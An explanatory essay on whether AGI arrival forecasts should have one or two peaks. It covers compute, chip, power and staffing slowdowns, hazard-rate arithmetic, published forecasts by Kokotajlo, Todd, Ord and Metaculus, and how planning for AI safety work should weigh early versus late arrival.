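Suppose that AGI requires between 0 and 15 more factors of ten of effective compute, with every amount equally likely. If effective compute grows by 1.25 factors of ten a year, each year covers a twelfth of that range, so AGI has about an 8% chance of arriving in any given year. If growth slows to 0.25 factors of ten a year, the annual chance falls below 2%, even though the estimate of what AGI requires hasn't changed.

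Aschenbrenner expects such a slowdown because companies can make some of the current gains only once. They can raise spending on a model from a million dollars to $100 billion or more, but after that it can't grow much faster than the economy. They can replace general-purpose chips with chips designed for AI, but only until every chip is specialised. Most of the best scientists will eventually be working on AI, so algorithms should improve more slowly too, though he calls this the hardest part to predict.

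In a 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the yearly probability of AGI "craters" after 2030. He called this "this decade or bust", but added that "bust" meant a lower probability per year. Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, updated October 2026) makes a similar argument but puts more weight on research staff. Discoveries get harder, so a steady pace of progress requires ever more researchers. Todd expects growth in computing power and staff to slow between about 2028 and 2032. If both slow dramatically, he thinks progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

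Forecasts based on computing power have a long and mixed record. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain and predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. How much computing power AGI requires is still a guess, so a forecaster could be right about the coming slowdown and wrong about whether AGI will arrive before it.

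### Money, chips, power and staff in 2026

Investment has not begun to slow. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Another four years of 77% growth would bring their annual spending to about $7.1 trillion in 2030, nearly 7% of current world output. Growth at that rate can't last much beyond 2030.

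AI companies might be able to pay for much of this themselves. Todd puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $100 billion a year and finds that it has at least tripled every year since 2022. At that rate it would reach $10 trillion in about four years, but he thinks systems that earned so much would probably be close to AGI. Money is therefore most likely to run short if customers are disappointed with AI by then.

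Chips are a firmer limit. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to late July 2026 was 106% higher than a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). Todd estimates that chips also become about 1.6 times as efficient at AI work each year. Together, these growth rates are consistent with his estimate that the computing power available for AI triples every year.

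Part of that growth came from displacing phone chips at the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes all the leading AI chips. AI chips now take up around half of its most advanced capacity, so this source of growth will end after one more doubling. TSMC would then need new factories, which require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Todd thinks ASML may be able to support only about 20% more chips a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by 56% a year, and a hundredfold increase would take about ten years instead of four.

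Growth in a leading company's computing power could slow even without a chip shortage. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's computing power will grow 40-fold by December 2027, as the world's supply grows about tenfold (2.25-fold a year) and the company's share of it grows fourfold (1.5-fold a year). That share cannot exceed 100%, so the company's growth must eventually fall from about 3.4-fold a year to 2.25-fold or less.

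Todd estimated in March 2025 that AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and that another tenfold increase would take this to 40%. He assumed that chip sales would stay at their March 2025 level. Nvidia's data-centre sales in a single recent quarter were $89 billion, close to the $100 billion of AI chips that Todd says it sold in all of 2024, so 4% is probably too low.

The largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026). Using 40% of American generating capacity for AI would require building more than 500 sites of that size. Companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for electricity, because it is a small part of the cost of running AI, but they would still have to wait for power stations and overcome local opposition.

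The evidence on research staff is the weakest. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate it would have more than 50,000 by 2030, and rivals would be trying to hire the same people. But AI now does part of the research, and if its share keeps growing, a shortage of people may matter much less.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing exponentially until 2030, but it names a change in investors' mood as one of the more credible reasons for an earlier slowdown. The 2026 figures therefore support Aschenbrenner's claim that the current pace is temporary, though they don't show that progress will stop. A shortage that cost AI companies trillions of dollars would give them a strong incentive to build more chip factories and power stations.

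### Why a slowdown gives only one peak

Suppose AGI's hazard rate, the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, is 10% from 2027 to 2030 and 3% after that. Todd's slowdown implies roughly this drop, since progress 2.5 to 3.5 times slower would reduce 10% to 3 or 4%.

The chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The chance that it has not arrived n years after 2030 is 0.656 × 0.97ⁿ, which falls below one half in the ninth year, so the median is 2039. But AGI has only a 1.5% chance of arriving in 2039, compared with 10% in 2027, and a 36% chance of arriving after 2050.

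This forecast starts high and has a long, thin tail, with no second peak. The probability that AGI arrives in a given year is the hazard rate multiplied by the chance that AGI has not arrived earlier. That chance can only fall over time, so the yearly probability can't rise unless the hazard rate does. A slowdown lowers the hazard rate, so it can't create a second peak by itself.

The same forecast can still appear to have two peaks, depending on how someone groups the years. In this table each period is twice as long as the one before:

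| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in the period | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 9% | 9% |
| 2029–2030 | 15% | 7.7% |
| 2031–2034 | 8% | 1.9% |
| 2035–2042 | 13% | 1.6% |
| 2043–2058 | 18% | 1.1% |
| 2059–2090 | 17% | 0.5% |

The middle column peaks just before 2030 and again around the middle of the century, while the right-hand column falls throughout. A graph with a logarithmic time axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples of time, would also show two peaks. "This decade or much later" is therefore a fair description of where the probability lies, although no single later year is especially likely.

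### What would produce a second peak

A forecaster might believe that current methods will lead to AGI soon or not at all. Suppose she gives each possibility a 50% chance. If current methods are enough, her forecast is a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of two years. If AGI needs a new paradigm, the curve is centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. Her combined forecast gives AGI about a 10% chance of arriving in 2030, 0.9% in 2036 and 2% in 2050. It has two peaks, though the later one is a fifth as high.

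The dip depends on her assumption that a new paradigm is unlikely to arrive in the 2030s. If researchers were equally likely to make the breakthrough in any year, starting now, and could use it at once, the yearly probability of AGI would keep falling after 2030. Todd estimates that advances as fundamental as deep learning come about once every ten years. At that rate, the chance of at least one by the end of 2036 is 63%, though it might not be the one AGI requires.

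Someone can also believe that AGI needs new methods without expecting it to arrive late. Yann LeCun wants to replace language models with something else, yet Todd quotes him as saying in 2025 that it would take "several years" and perhaps not decades.

Patel's example of a missing ability is lasting learning. An employee gets better with practice, but a language model loses most of what it learned in a session when it ends. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He sees no obvious way to add this ability to current models and gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

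One of the *AI 2027* writers replied that he gave even odds of this by the end of 2028. He expects AI to speed up AI research first, so that an idea that would otherwise have come in 2032 comes within months. Even if AGI needs a breakthrough, automated research could then produce it soon enough to fill in the dip between the two peaks.

Someone who accepts the slowdown could also expect AGI to require more computing power than the current boom will supply. Suppose her best guess is that AGI requires eight more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with a standard deviation of three. Suppose also that effective compute grows by five orders of magnitude by the end of 2030 and by a quarter of an order of magnitude each year after that. Her probability that AGI arrives in a given year reaches 8% in 2030, falls to 2% as growth slows, and climbs to 3.3% around 2042, when effective compute reaches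 her best guess. This probability rises again because effective compute, though growing slowly, is still approaching the level she considers most likely to be required.

A political pause would produce the clearest second peak. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, is 10% in 2027 and 2028, 1% during a twenty-year pause and 10% again afterwards. The overall probability that AGI arrives in a particular year would then fall to about 0.7% by 2048 and jump to 6.6% in 2049. Scott Alexander's estimate of a 40% chance of a well-designed pause is therefore a better reason to expect two peaks than the argument about computing power.

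### What forecasters have published

The philosopher Toby Ord collected several AGI forecasts in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He found that nearly all of them peak fairly soon and then have a long tail. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast peaks in 2028, although he gives AGI only a 27% chance of arriving by then. Ord describes the Metaculus forecast as very broad, with the same shape.

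| Forecaster | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Todd, October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | Early 2030s | 40% in the next few years, 30% later but before 2036, 30% for everything else |
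| Patel, June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as well as a person | 2032 | "Super wide" |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Not stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Not stated |

The forecasters are predicting different events, so their medians differ partly because of their definitions. A commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that even his single definition combines abilities that may arrive years apart. Ord replied that a more exact definition would be less useful. For example, the date by which AI can do 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on the last 1%, which may be jobs that the law reserves for people.

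Kokotajlo's, Todd's and Ord's figures are detailed enough to give rough hazard rates:

| Forecaster | First few years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 11% a year until January 2029 | 15% until 2033, 10% until 2037, at most 6% until 2050 |
| Todd | 15% a year until the end of 2029 | 11% from 2030 to 2035 |
| Ord | 3% a year until 2029 | 6% until 2038, then about 2% |

None of these forecasts has a hazard rate that drops sharply in 2030. Kokotajlo's and Ord's both rise before they fall. Todd's falls by only about a quarter, because he thinks AI may be so close to automating coding by 2029 that even slow progress would be enough to get there. He warns that his percentages can move by 25 points from one day to the next. In the March 2025 version of his article, he described only two futures, transformative AI by about 2030 or a long slowdown, which he considered about equally likely.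 He has since added a medium scenario that covers the early 2030s, where a dip would be.

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, includes the slowdown in its forecasts and gets a long tail, as in the hazard-rate example. In a reply to a reader, it attributed the tail partly to slower growth in computing power and human labour in later years.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have become earlier since the end of 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The term means a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates again, with somewhat more confidence.

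One published forecast, *Views on when AGI comes*, puts more weight on later years. It gives AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40 to 45% chance in the following 45 or so, with a median around 2075. At the middle of each range, the yearly probability nearly doubles, from about 0.5% to 0.9%. Its reason is that AI still lacks some necessary ideas. The forecast has no early peak, so it doesn't have two peaks.

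### One forecaster or two camps

A group's combined forecast can have two peaks even if no member's forecast does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Averaging their forecasts would probably produce a peak before 2030 and a lower one later. The two peaks would come from the disagreement between them, since neither thinks AGI will come either soon or late but not in between.

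Such disagreements can persist after long discussion. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* records a debate in which one participant gave about a 50% chance to rapid, unlimited self-improvement by 2029. By the end, the other still didn't understand how anyone had become so confident.

Averaging two camps' forecasts produces two peaks only if each camp is fairly confident. For two equally weighted bell curves of the same width, the centres must be more than two standard deviations apart. If one camp centred its forecast on 2030 and the other on 2045, each would need a standard deviation under 7.5 years, which means an 80% interval shorter than about 19 years. Kokotajlo's interval is wider, even though he is known for expecting AGI early. Forecasts with long tails aren't bell curves, but overlap removes the dip between them in the same way.

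Ord illustrates this overlap using 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra of when AI could replace people in 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same shape and covered many of the same years. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier. Ord also suspects that some apparent disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same forecast. A person can believe, as Ord does, that AI may transform the world within a few years but will more likely take 10 to 20.

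Someone who can't tell which camp is right may reasonably adopt the average of their forecasts, including any dip. But she should expect to abandon it quickly. If the early 2030s passed without AGI, she would conclude that the camp expecting an early date was probably wrong, and her forecast would have only the later peak.

### Two peaks in dates and two peaks in effects

A forecast of AI's effects could have two peaks even if the forecast of AGI's arrival date has only one. In the hazard-rate example, AGI has about a 52% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. If economic growth jumped to 30% a year soon after AGI and stayed at 2.5% without it, a forecast of growth in 2045 would have one peak near 2.5% and another near 30%.

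Aschenbrenner thinks the drop-in remote worker may arrive before most companies have finished adapting to its weaker predecessors, which would make AI's economic value jump suddenly.

Slow adoption could have the opposite effect. Suppose AGI is likely to arrive either around 2030 or around 2050, and companies and governments then take 5 to 30 years to put it to use. AGI from either date could transform the economy in 2055, so the two peaks for economic transformation would largely merge. The effects on growth would not form two distinct peaks either if economists are right that even rapid AI progress would raise growth to only about 3.5%.

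A dip in the probability of AGI arriving between an early and a late peak would therefore not make middle outcomes unlikely. Patel expects that if AI progress is slower, the world may look relatively normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s. In Todd's long scenario, AI automates a great deal of clearly defined work but can't do the long, ill-defined projects that would transform science or the economy. In both scenarios, firms and governments would still be adapting to powerful but limited AI during those years.

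### Planning for the whole range

Ord argues that people should plan for every date they consider credible. He criticises policymakers for choosing whichever date is convenient on the grounds that experts can't rule it out, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. He also criticises them for waiting until the uncertainty goes away, since it will probably last until it is too late to prepare.

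He wants governments, universities and civil society to prepare more for early arrival, when they would be least ready. But he thinks people who already work on AI safety may be focusing too much on the next few years. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the United States will be on its third presidential term from now, China may have caught up in chips, and different companies may lead the field. Plans that depend on who is in charge today would then be of little use. Safety advocates might also have lost credibility after years of warning about events that had not happened.

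A longer period before transformative AI would make slow projects worthwhile, such as founding a research field or training students. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about 20%. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives early.

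Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with much of this on LessWrong and in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines*, but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. He thinks their work has more influence if AI comes early, because fewer people are doing it, the world will have changed less by then, and the danger is greater. He also expects work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI comes late, while the reverse may not be true. He accepts that longer timelines might favour work on making a good future better, but doubts that this should be a large share of the effort.

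Greenblatt's conclusion depends partly on his estimate of a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years and another helps only if it arrives later. At Ord's 20%, the first project would have to do more than four times as much good as the second to be the better choice. At Greenblatt's 50%, it would only have to do slightly more. If Greenblatt is right that work for early dates also helps if AI arrives later, the first project could do less good than these figures require and still be the better choice.

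However, the two men gave probabilities for different events. AI could automate AI research some years before it doubled the rate of technological progress, so they may disagree less about the dates than their estimates of 20% and 50% suggest.
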